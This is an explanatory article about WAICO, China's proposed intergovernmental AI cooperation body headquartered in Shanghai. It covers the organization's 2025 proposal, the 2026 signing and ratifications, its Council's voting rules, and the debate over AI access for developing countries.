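# The World AI Cooperation Organization: China's international body for AI governance

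## How the organization came about, from 2023 to December 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body for cooperation on the development and governance of AI, with its seat in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025. Twenty-nine states, including China, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and China became the first to ratify it in November. At that point the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, though its officials still described the organization as being in preparation.

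The last public step before the signing was a press conference on 17 June 2026, held by the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, on a policy white paper titled "More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions". Zhao (2026), in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said there that China was accelerating preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties to join in promoting AI for good. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then answered a question on AI governance, mostly by describing what China was already doing. He said it ran training programs for developing countries, shared open-source technology, and worked on AI with the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies,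 and of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic bloc. He added that Shanghai would host a high-level meeting on AI governance in July.

The announcement gave few details. CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, described the new body as "tentatively planned to be headquartered in Shanghai" and as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Neither report mentions a treaty text, a founding date or any government that had agreed to join. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which appeared the same day, looked ahead to July but said only that preparations would "continue to move forward". Readers could not have learned from these accounts that a signing ceremony was 29 days away. Since 29 governments were ready to sign by then, the drafting was presumably well advanced in June,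 but China had not made it public.

### The initiatives of 2023 and 2024

WAICO grew out of a series of Chinese policy documents on AI. The earliest is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) summarizes it as a call for an open, inclusive and fair approach to developing and governing AI. The initiative set out principles but created no institution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

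In 2024 China added the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Cao summarizes its purpose as bridging the AI and digital divides and ensuring that the Global South benefits equitably from AI. China has since made its case for WAICO in largely the same terms.

The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The name is political rather than geographic (much of the Global South lies north of the equator). There is no official list of members, but China considers itself one.

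The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to AI models, computing power, data and skills. Chinese officials also speak of an "intelligence divide". Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026) reports that Wang told Guterres in July 2026 that WAICO would help the Global South avert a new one. The gap can also involve electricity, as it does in Kazakhstan, one of the states that signed the agreement. Kazakhstan plans two data-center blocks of 125 megawatts each at Ekibastuz, a coal and power-station city in the north. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body’s First Meeting* (2026), they would use about 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load, and in 2025 the country already had to import nearly 1.5 billion from Russia to cover a shortfall. Money for chips alone would not close such a gap. Kazakhstan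 is far from the worst placed of the signatories, since it has abundant energy resources, a ministry for AI and foreign investors.

Capacity-building is help that lets a country use, build and regulate AI itself. It can include training courses for officials and engineers, equipment, or shared models, and is meant to leave the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that "no country should remain merely a consumer of AI."

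### The proposal of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, in a speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Cao, Li said that machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI had caused widespread concern, and that societies needed to agree on how to balance development against security. He said global AI governance was fragmented, so countries should coordinate and work toward a framework of rules with broad consensus. He also offered Chinese cooperation on open-source software and hardware.

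On the same day, the conference adopted a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls on all parties to work in solidarity on AI development and governance. The plan, a conference document that binds nobody, is easily confused with the proposal because the two came out within hours of each other. The proposal was for a permanent institution, which would need members, money and a legal basis.

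China disclosed little about any of these in 2025. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, described the charter's details as "still under wraps". But Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. The organization's abbreviation was not settled either, and Outlook Business used WACO.

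Li had in mind an intergovernmental organization, a body that states create by treaty and join as members. The treaty makes the body a legal entity that can hire staff, sign contracts and hold a budget. It normally also provides for a meeting of all members and a secretariat. The World Health Organization is an example. The G20, by contrast, holds a leaders' meeting every year but has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Using a treaty made WAICO slower to set up than a forum like the G20 would have been, because each state has to go through its own procedure for joining, but it also makes the organization harder to abandon.

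WAICO has nearly the same name as WAIC, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which is held in Shanghai for a few days each year. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July, according to CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), and WAICO's signing ceremony took place the day before it opened. Fudan University counted more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions at the 2025 conference, with ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries taking part. Governments commit to nothing by attending WAIC, so their attendance is weak evidence of support for WAICO, although Chinese accounts tend to report the two together.

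Xi raised the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit. Xi also described the organization in more detail than Li had. He hoped it would supply the world with "public goods" on AI, meaning things that every country can use, through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. Standards later became a sensitive subject, since whoever writes them can influence which products comply.

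### The signing in July 2026

Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, almost a year after Li's speech. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), reports 29 signatories and describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The agreement places the organization's seat, previously tentative, in Shanghai.

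Governments sent officials of quite different ranks. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the president's office. Guterres attended as a guest. Outside China, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also reported a treaty with 29 signatories.

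Xi announced the organization's establishment the next day in his speech at the opening of WAIC, calling it "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Xinhua, the state news agency, credited the founding to mankind in its headline. The announcement was legally premature, because representatives had signed a text but no state had yet ratified it.

Eight more states signed at the end of July. *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), from China's state television channel CCTV News, lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo. Vietnam's chargé d'affaires in China (the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence) signed for Vietnam, and the other five states' ambassadors to China signed for theirs. An English version of the same news, Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister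 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), calls the same treaty a "Convention" in its headline and an "Agreement" in its body.

### What a signature commits a state to

These ceremonies produced 37 signatures. Signing is usually the first of two steps by which a state joins a treaty. It signals that the government accepts the text and intends to join, but it does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, the state should still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

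Ratification is the binding consent that comes later, often after a vote in the legislature. Some states call this consent acceptance or approval, usually because their own law lets the cabinet decide without parliament, but it has the same effect internationally.

Even after a state ratifies a treaty, it is not bound until the treaty enters into force, which normally requires a set number of ratifications. If the text sets no condition, the Vienna Convention requires every state that negotiated it to consent first. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas, for example, needed 60 ratifications, so the first 59 states to ratify had to wait for others. Morocco and Sierra Leone carried it past that number in September 2025, and it was then due to take effect in January 2026, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*.

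Russia signed the WAICO agreement in July and consented to be bound by it in November, through a separate decree. Its cabinet approved signature in an order issued in July. *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta, reports that the order was published on 17 July, the day after Oreshkin signed.

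China uses the phrase "founding member" for states that signed early. According to the foreign ministry's account of 16 July, the 29 states became founding members by signing. They therefore received the title before any state had consented to be bound, so the number of founding members measures declared intentions rather than how many governments have taken on obligations.

### Ratification and the position in December 2026

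China ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after signing it. The decision came from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that exercises many of the powers of China's parliament between its yearly sessions. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints the full text, a single sentence ratifying the agreement that the government's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists the vote among the many items at the committee's closing meeting, along with a law against cross-border corruption, another on activities in Antarctica and a revision of the Water Law.

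Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the vote, as reported by Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He said that China, as the organization's initiator and host, had taken the lead in ratifying, and that this showed its sincerity about setting the organization up. He put the number of founding members at 38, without listing them, and invited more countries to join. The total is one more than the 37 signatures of July, so another state had evidently joined the count by 9 November.

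Russia was next to act in public. On 18 November the government published a decree, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, in which it resolves "to accept" the agreement, as quoted in Kazakov (2026), *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of Russia's state news agency, uses China's word for its own ratification in the headline but quotes the decree as accepting the agreement. "Accepted" is the accurate term, and acceptance has the same legal weight as ratification.

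Russia's one remaining step was to notify the Chinese government of its acceptance, which the decree instructs the foreign ministry to do. This instruction suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original text and records each state's consent. Until the notice arrives, such a decree is only a decision in domestic law. Neither Kazakov nor Sputnik reports that the ministry had sent the notice.

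By the start of December 2026, China had ratified the agreement and Russia had decided to accept it. Other signatories may also have completed their procedures, since a cabinet decree in a smaller country can easily go unnoticed abroad. No government appears to have announced that the agreement is in force. Guo's remarks on 9 November also suggest that it was not yet in force, since he spoke of preparing the organization and of China's intention to push for it to start operating as an actual entity.

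China also does not appear to have announced a head, a staff or a date for a first meeting. On 17 July, Tokayev told the WAIC opening that Kazakhstan was ready to host the first meeting in Astana, its capital. He also asked for Kazakhstan to host the organization's Central Asian office and proposed a permanent expert platform on AI regulation, standards and ethics, with common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. In the November remarks that Cao and Sun report, Guo did not respond to the offer to host the first meeting.

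## What the founding agreement says

The July 2026 agreement is WAICO's constitution and creates its organs. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), an article on the organization's future work, lists the agreement's contents as purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership, among other matters.

The official summaries describe WAICO's purposes at length but do not explain who funds it, who appoints the head of the Secretariat or how a member leaves. The treaty may still have rules on these points, as treaties of this kind usually do. If it has no rule on leaving, the general law of treaties provides one, but that law does not cover an organization's finances or the appointment of its head.

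### Purposes and principles

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organization aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development healthy, orderly, "beneficial, safe and fair". SESEC, a European-funded office in Beijing that follows Chinese work on technical standards, gives a longer summary in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. According to this summary, the organization aims to close the digital and AI divides, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, mitigate risks, which the summary does not specify, and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

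According to the ministry's account, the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC's account includes the Charter's principles as well. The purposes, in Article 1, include promoting respect for human rights. The principles, in Article 2, include the sovereign equality of states and a bar on UN intervention in their domestic affairs. The difference matters a little because, if one government cited the purposes to get WAICO to discuss the use of facial recognition against protesters, another could cite the principles to keep the subject off the agenda.

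SESEC also lists respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". In AI policy, sovereignty usually means that each state decides which systems to allow and what content they may produce. "Civilizational diversity" is a phrase from Chinese diplomacy for the view that countries with different histories need not adopt the same political values.

The agreement is also "people-centered" in the ministry's English, or "human-centric" in SESEC's. Neither defines the term. It could mean protecting individuals affected by AI systems, or raising the living standards of a whole population. These aims can conflict, for example when a health ministry wants to pool patients' records to train a diagnostic model. The last principle the ministry lists, "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", is a formula China has long used for the Belt and Road Initiative, its program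 of building infrastructure abroad.

Principles this broad rarely oblige a state to do anything specific, but they affect how lawyers read the rest of the text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers must interpret each term in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Because sovereignty is one of the principles, it would be hard to argue that an ambiguous clause requires a member to change its own AI law.

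### Functions and first priorities

Six members of the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, are among WAICO's first signatories. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonizing technical standards, ensuring that AI systems are interoperable, and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

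A technical standard is a document that specifies how to build, test or describe a product. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Harmonizing standards means aligning different countries' versions, so that a developer can test a system once instead of again for each market. WAICO could do this by writing new standards or by recommending existing ones, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). RCC's short list does not specify which.

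Interoperability means that systems from different makers work together. For example, a hospital whose software works with several language models can change supplier without rebuilding the software. Open-source work includes shared code and tools, and in practice often open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

Xinhua reported three priorities for the organization's future work, and standards are not among them. The first priority is capacity-building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. Its stated goal is to make AI technology and services easier to obtain, so that developing countries benefit equally.

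The second priority is to match supply with demand. A government or company that needed to forecast crop disease, for example, would use the organization to find a supplier with a suitable model, and perhaps computing capacity to run it. Xinhua connects this work with "AI+", China's domestic policy of spreading AI through every sector of the economy, which members would pursue according to their own conditions. It also mentions industrial cooperation and jointly built open-source projects. This priority is the closest of the three to trade promotion. Suppliers could come from any member, but China has by far the largest AI industry among the signatories.

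The third is support for the UN. WAICO would help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024, and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Xinhua adds that members will explore cooperation with the UN and other international and regional organizations, so the agreement did not by itself make WAICO part of the UN system.

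The emphasis seems to have shifted since 2025, when Ma Zhaoxu expected the organization to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. By November 2026, according to Cao and Sun, the foreign ministry spokesman was describing its focus as practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder*, from Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, likewise presents the body as a way to unite countries' efforts in developing AI technologies. The reason for the shift may be that training courses are easier to agree on than rules. But China announced these planned priorities before the Council had met, and the Council could reorder them. According to RCC, standards remain among the organization's functions, so it could take them up later without amending its treaty.

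### Members and observers

Any state can join, according to SESEC, which mentions no test of political system, income or technical ability. It does not describe the admission procedure, which could limit which states are admitted. In some organizations, a state joins by depositing a document accepting the treaty. In others, the existing members vote on each applicant, so a state can join only if enough of them approve.

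States that missed the signing ceremony could still sign, as eight did at the end of July. A state that never signs can usually accede, which means giving binding consent in a single step. SESEC describes the eight as "acceding", but they signed, so they still have to ratify.

The word "state" excludes some important participants in AI. The European Union regulates AI for 27 countries but is not a state, and treaties that admit it normally include a special clause. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has no realistic prospect of joining a body that China hosts, since China regards it as one of its provinces.

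SESEC reports that the Council may give observer status to any non-member state and to intergovernmental organizations. Observers can typically attend meetings and speak but not vote. This status would let a government follow the work, and perhaps influence it, without ratifying the agreement. SESEC mentions no equivalent for companies, universities or campaign groups. Companies, which build nearly all advanced AI models, would probably take part through the subsidiary bodies and working groups that the Council may set up as needed.

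Chinese officials have also tried to reassure governments that fear having to choose between blocs. Xinhua reports that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The article gives this as background, without attributing it to a particular clause. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that might be necessary.

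### The Council and the Secretariat

Article 5(1) creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. The Council makes the decisions under Article 6(1), and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council evidently consists of all the members, because its quorum is a share of "all Member States".

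Larger organizations often have a third organ between the members' assembly and the secretariat. The World Health Organization has an assembly of all its members, which meets once a year, and an executive board of 34 that prepares the assembly's decisions and follows up on them. WAICO has no such board, so its Secretariat in Shanghai is likely to do much of the work between annual sessions. The Secretariat would normally draft the agenda, write the background papers and choose the experts to consult. The Council could create a board as a subsidiary body if members thought the Secretariat had too much freedom.

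The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Under this common UN wording, members are expected to consider regional balance, but there is no fixed rotation or quota. Magliveras notes that the agreement gives no further details of the Chairperson's authority or functions, and presumes that the Council's rules of procedure will supply them.

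That leaves much for the first members to decide. The rules of procedure will probably determine who may put an item on the agenda, whether the Council can meet between annual sessions and how long a Chairperson serves. Only states that have ratified the agreement by the time these rules are adopted will have a vote on them. The official accounts attach no legal privilege to the title of founding member, but founding members that ratify early can shape the rules that later members will have to accept.

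The official summaries also do not specify who appoints the head of the Secretariat. In most intergovernmental organizations the members elect this person, sometimes from candidates that a smaller board has selected. If the Council chooses under its ordinary voting rule, China will need the support of many other members to install its preferred candidate. It would need far less support if the treaty let the host country nominate. It is also unclear whether the treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, as Article 100 of the UN Charter does for UN staff. The ministry's word "independent" suggests such a rule but does not confirm one.

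Funding is another source of influence. Members of an organization may owe fixed contributions, which the plenary usually sets according to national income, or they may contribute voluntarily. China's economy is larger than those of all the other signatories combined, so a scale based purely on income would assign it more than half of the budget. The UN caps any one member's share at 22 percent to avoid this kind of dependence. If contributions are voluntary, donors can usually choose which projects to support, and China would be the most likely main donor. Under either system, the Council could formally control the budget while China provided most of the money.

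### How the Council votes

According to Magliveras, Article 7 contains the voting rule. The Council takes decisions at its plenary sessions, which at least two-thirds of all member states must attend. It first tries to reach consensus, which normally means that no member formally objects. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

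This rule is based on the number of states, so on its face China's vote counts the same as Lesotho's. No member has a veto, so a single objector can delay a decision while members seek consensus but cannot block it permanently.

Well under two-thirds of the members can pass a decision, because the quorum and voting fractions multiply. With 38 members, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 are enough to win a vote. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller Council, which WAICO will have at first unless most signatories ratify before the agreement takes effect.

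| Member states | Quorum | Votes that carry a decision when only a quorum attends | Votes that block a decision when every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 13 |

Abstentions could further lower the number of votes needed. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members that vote for or against. If WAICO's Council adopts the same definition and six of 26 states present abstain, 14 votes will be enough to pass a decision.

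A minority can also block a decision by staying away, because the Council has no quorum if 13 of 38 members are absent. Magliveras expects Article 7 to cause some problems early on, and attendance could well be one of them. Many signatories have small foreign ministries and would have to send someone to Shanghai each year, although an ambassador in Beijing could presumably attend.

Someone also has to judge when "every effort has been exhausted." In most bodies that is the chair, subject to challenge by the members. A Chairperson could help the majority by calling a vote early, or help the objectors by prolonging negotiations. Even if the Council seldom votes, the possibility of a vote gives an isolated objector a reason to settle for small changes to a text before the majority passes it anyway.

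### From a proposed standard to a member's duties

Kazakhstan's president has suggested that the organization could work on common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. Suppose the agreement is in force, all 38 founding members have ratified it, and Kazakhstan proposes a standard test for AI that reads chest X-rays.

Kazakhstan would probably begin by sending its proposal to the Secretariat for the next plenary session. The Council could refer it to a working group, which would have to settle technical points such as how many images to use, from which countries, and how many missed tumors to tolerate. Countries have much of their influence at this stage. A country that sends experienced engineers can write most of a draft, while one that sends a single diplomat might only comment on it. The draft would then return to the plenary. If the Council meets only once a year, these steps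 alone would take at least a year from the first discussion.

Suppose that 30 members attend, more than the required 26, but they can't reach consensus because several want more test images from African hospitals. The Chairperson calls a vote and six members abstain. If abstentions do not count, the standard needs 16 of the remaining 24 votes, so 16 of the 38 members can pass it.

Whether members must follow a Council decision depends on the agreement, since an international organization's decisions bind its members only as far as its treaty provides. The UN Charter expressly makes Security Council decisions binding, whereas most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Xinhua's assurance about unnecessary constraints and the agreement's emphasis on sovereignty suggest that a WAICO standard would be a recommendation. Kazakhstan could then adopt the X-ray test in its own law, and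 a state that had voted against it could ignore it. Decisions about the organization's own affairs, such as its budget or rules of procedure, are different, because an organization could hardly function if members were free to disregard them.

If the treaty makes such decisions binding, every member would have to apply the test, including those that opposed it. Members would also need a way to put it into domestic law. Most organizations can enforce such a duty only by reporting who has complied.

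A voluntary standard can acquire legal force later. The simplest way is for a health ministry to buy only X-ray software that passes the test. Trade law can also give a standard force, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The agreement covers goods, so it could apply to an X-ray machine with built-in AI but not to a chatbot used online.

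For a WAICO standard to count as international in this sense, the organization would have to be open to at least all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a body that new parties could join only by invitation did not qualify. WAICO's standards would therefore have a stronger claim to being international if any state can join by accepting the treaty than if the Council has to approve each applicant. WAICO's standards would also compete with those of ISO and others, which companies already use.

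### Leaving, settling disputes and changing the text

Treaties that establish international organizations usually let members leave after a period of notice, often a year. If the WAICO agreement has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention would allow a member to withdraw only if every party consents, the parties intended to permit withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In the last two cases, the member must give at least twelve months' notice. The World Health Organization's constitution has no exit clause, and the United States reserved a right to leave on one year's notice when it joined in 1948.

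Members would normally try to settle disputes over the agreement's meaning by negotiation first. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, in the treaty concerned or elsewhere. If the agreement names no court or arbitrator, a small member that disagrees with China about its own rights would in most cases have only diplomacy and its vote in the Council.

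Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the states that agree to it. Many organizations depart from this rule because it can leave members working under different versions of the same constitution. Amendments to the UN Charter, for example, bind every member once two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have adopted and ratified them. A similar clause in the WAICO agreement would allow a majority to give the organization new powers over a member's objection, which would make the exit clause more important.

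### Entry into force

The official summaries do not give the number of ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. China's ratification does not seem to have brought it into force, so it apparently needs more than one, although a waiting period after the last required ratification could also explain this. China's government is the likely depositary, so it will probably announce the date the agreement takes effect.

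A low threshold would let WAICO begin work sooner, but with fewer states in the first Council. If ten states were enough to start, five votes could elect the first Chairperson and adopt the rules of procedure with only a quorum present, unless the treaty sets a higher majority for those decisions. China and Russia have already completed their domestic decisions, so they are well placed to take part.

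## The case for it: countries left out of AI and the help they are offered

WAICO's supporters point out that a few countries and companies build nearly all advanced AI and earn most of the money from it, and that much the same countries write the rules for it. Other governments buy the technology on terms they had no part in setting. Supporters conclude that these governments need an organization that any state can join, that gives each member a vote, and that works mainly to widen access to AI.

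Xi made this argument in his speech at the opening of WAIC on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026). He presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South" and warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". He had begun the speech with the steam engine and electricity, so he probably meant that countries that got those technologies late stayed poor for generations. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai made the case at greater length for a forum at the same conference. As part of that work, Yao (2026) argues in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* that developing countries could remain suppliers of data and buyers of finished products, with little chance of moving into the more profitable work of building models.

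### How unequal the access is

Yao supports the argument with figures from UN agencies and research groups. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. On this measure, the gap is between the United States and China on one side and everyone else, including Europe, on the other. China has far more of the technology than any country it proposes to help.

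Yao measures computing power with the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In November 2025, North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the 500, and Africa, Latin America and Oceania together had 16. These regional totals are a rough guide, since Asia includes both Japan and Laos, and companies don't have to submit their AI data centers to the ranking. A more useful description comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, which says advanced data centers are mainly in the United States, China, Japan and the European Union.

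Many people can't use AI because they are offline. In 2023, 93 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 27 percent in low-income ones, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications. The ITU counted about 2.2 billion people offline in 2025, and free models can't help them until someone builds a network.

People who are online may pay more for the same AI service because of their language. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in Amharic or Thai may split into several, because the software that divides the text was trained mostly on English. If a question takes three times as many tokens in Swahili as in English, a Tanzanian company pays three times as much to ask it in Swahili. Yao blames mainstream Western services for this,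 but Chinese models divide text by similar methods and are trained mostly on Chinese and English, so switching to a Chinese supplier would not necessarily solve the problem.

Skilled workers are also scarce, and many emigrate. Yao cites studies which found that about a third of each year's computer science graduates from African universities eventually leave to work in richer countries. A training program can therefore help trainees without benefiting the country that sent them.

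Most of these figures measure who makes AI, not who gains from it. Kenya, for example, became a leader in mobile payments without manufacturing the phones. Supporters can reply, as UNCTAD does, that countries that only consume digital services hand over their raw data and then pay for products made from it. This is a good reason to want lower prices, better terms and models that work in local languages, but a weaker reason for every country to want its own advanced model, which few could afford.

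### A seat where the rules are made

The other half of the case is about who makes the rules. Guterres told the same WAIC audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reported. The main existing frameworks Yao names include the EU's AI Act, the AI code of the G7 group of rich democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies hosted by the OECD. Developing countries had little part in designing any of them, yet some of these rules apply abroad. A Kenyan company that sells diagnostic software to a German hospital has to meet the EU's requirements, although Kenya had no vote on them.

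At a summit in Paris in February 2025, five months before China proposed WAICO, Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, was already calling for adequate representation of developing countries in AI governance. He wanted institutions such as the UN to be involved, according to O Mundo Diplomático, a Brazilian news site.

By 2026 all states had a forum for discussing AI governance. The UN General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to every state and first met in Geneva in July. Earlier, 143 states had supported a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building. Yao acknowledges this progress but says the UN lacks resources and is slow to carry things out. The better argument for WAICO is therefore that developing countries can discuss AI at the UN, but no organization has the main job of delivering the technology to them.

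Yao lists the burden of following many separate AI forums among the obstacles for poorer countries, which have few specialists to send. WAICO adds another forum, so it would have to be useful enough to justify the diplomats' time.

### What the members hope to get

Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters in Shanghai that the benefit of joining was "to ensure Indonesia does not fall behind in AI development", according to the national news agency, ANTARA (2026). He also wanted AI that no single power monopolizes, and saw a "golden opportunity" for a founding member to influence how the organization develops.

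Kazakhstan made more specific requests. Besides the regional office and the first meeting, Tokayev proposed an international network of AI schools, centers of excellence and academic partnerships under WAICO, according to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) from Akorda, the Kazakh presidency. If members agreed, this would give WAICO a program of its own. He separately proposed to China a "digital bridge" for online trade between the two countries, which does not need WAICO.

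Pakistan has broader hopes for WAICO. *Deputy Prime Minister/Foreign Minister Senator Mohammad Ishaq Dar concluded his two-day visit* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as a platform for building capacity and bridging the digital divide. *Pakistan backs inclusive global AI governance at Shanghai conference* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the ministry also wants countries to share AI's benefits equitably and developing countries to have more opportunities to take part in the industry.

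Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service. His request is a useful test of the whole project, because computing power is expensive and a supplier cannot give the same chip to two countries.

South Africa's science minister, Blade Nzimande, promised to support making WAICO operational. SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026) reports that he discussed joint research centers and laboratories in a separate meeting with his Chinese counterpart. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, attached less importance to joining. He told TechCentral, a South African technology news site, that WAICO carries no binding commitments and that the country "is not choosing sides".

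Malatsi's remark may explain much of the organization's appeal. If joining requires little of a government and doesn't restrict its other partnerships, even a small chance of training or equipment is reason enough to sign. In that case, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much help governments expect.

Brazil's government does not appear to have published its reasons for joining. Forum Macao is a body that promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries. Its *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) connects the decision with growing cooperation on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, and also mentions a stronger voice for the Global South. That is consistent with Vieira's position in Paris, but he was not speaking about WAICO.

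### What China pledged and what it has delivered

The help on offer by late 2026 came from the Chinese government or from companies. None of it appeared to come from WAICO itself, which had announced no staff or budget. Xi made the announcements in the first three rows of the table on 17 July, and everything else in the table comes from Yao.

| Help | Provider | Delivered | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
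| Training | Chinese government | A third workshop, in October 2025, for 38 people from 21 countries | 5,000 places for developing countries over five years |
| MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system | China Meteorological Administration | In place in 7 countries by April 2026, with cloud-based use in more than 40 | Use by 30 countries within five years |
| AI application centers | Chinese government, with six regional groups | A plan for the center with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Six centers within five years |
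| Open-weight models | Alibaba and other companies | More than 400 models in Alibaba's Qwen series by February 2026 | No fixed number |
| A Lao-language model | A joint Chinese-Lao center | LaoAI, released in September 2025 | More computing infrastructure and models for particular industries |

The training pledge is the easiest to check. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the UN's intellectual property agency, called it "a real number that will have to be met" in CGTN's *World AI Conference*, a set of interviews with guests. Xi offered 1,000 places a year to developing countries in general. There are about 130 of them, so each would get seven or eight places a year if they were divided equally. If China instead reserved all the places for WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get 27 a year, or 135 over the whole period.

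The value of 135 training places depends on the size of the country. Lesotho, with about 2.3 million people, would have one trainee for every 17,000. Its government could staff an AI regulator and several ministries with people who had taken a course. Pakistan, with some 250 million people, would have one trainee for every 1.85 million. Yao reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei has signed an agreement to train 20,000 young people in Peru alone, four times Xi's total for the developing world. The courses may be very different, though. Xi did not give the length or content of his, and "training and seminar programs" could mean a week of lectures or a year in a laboratory.

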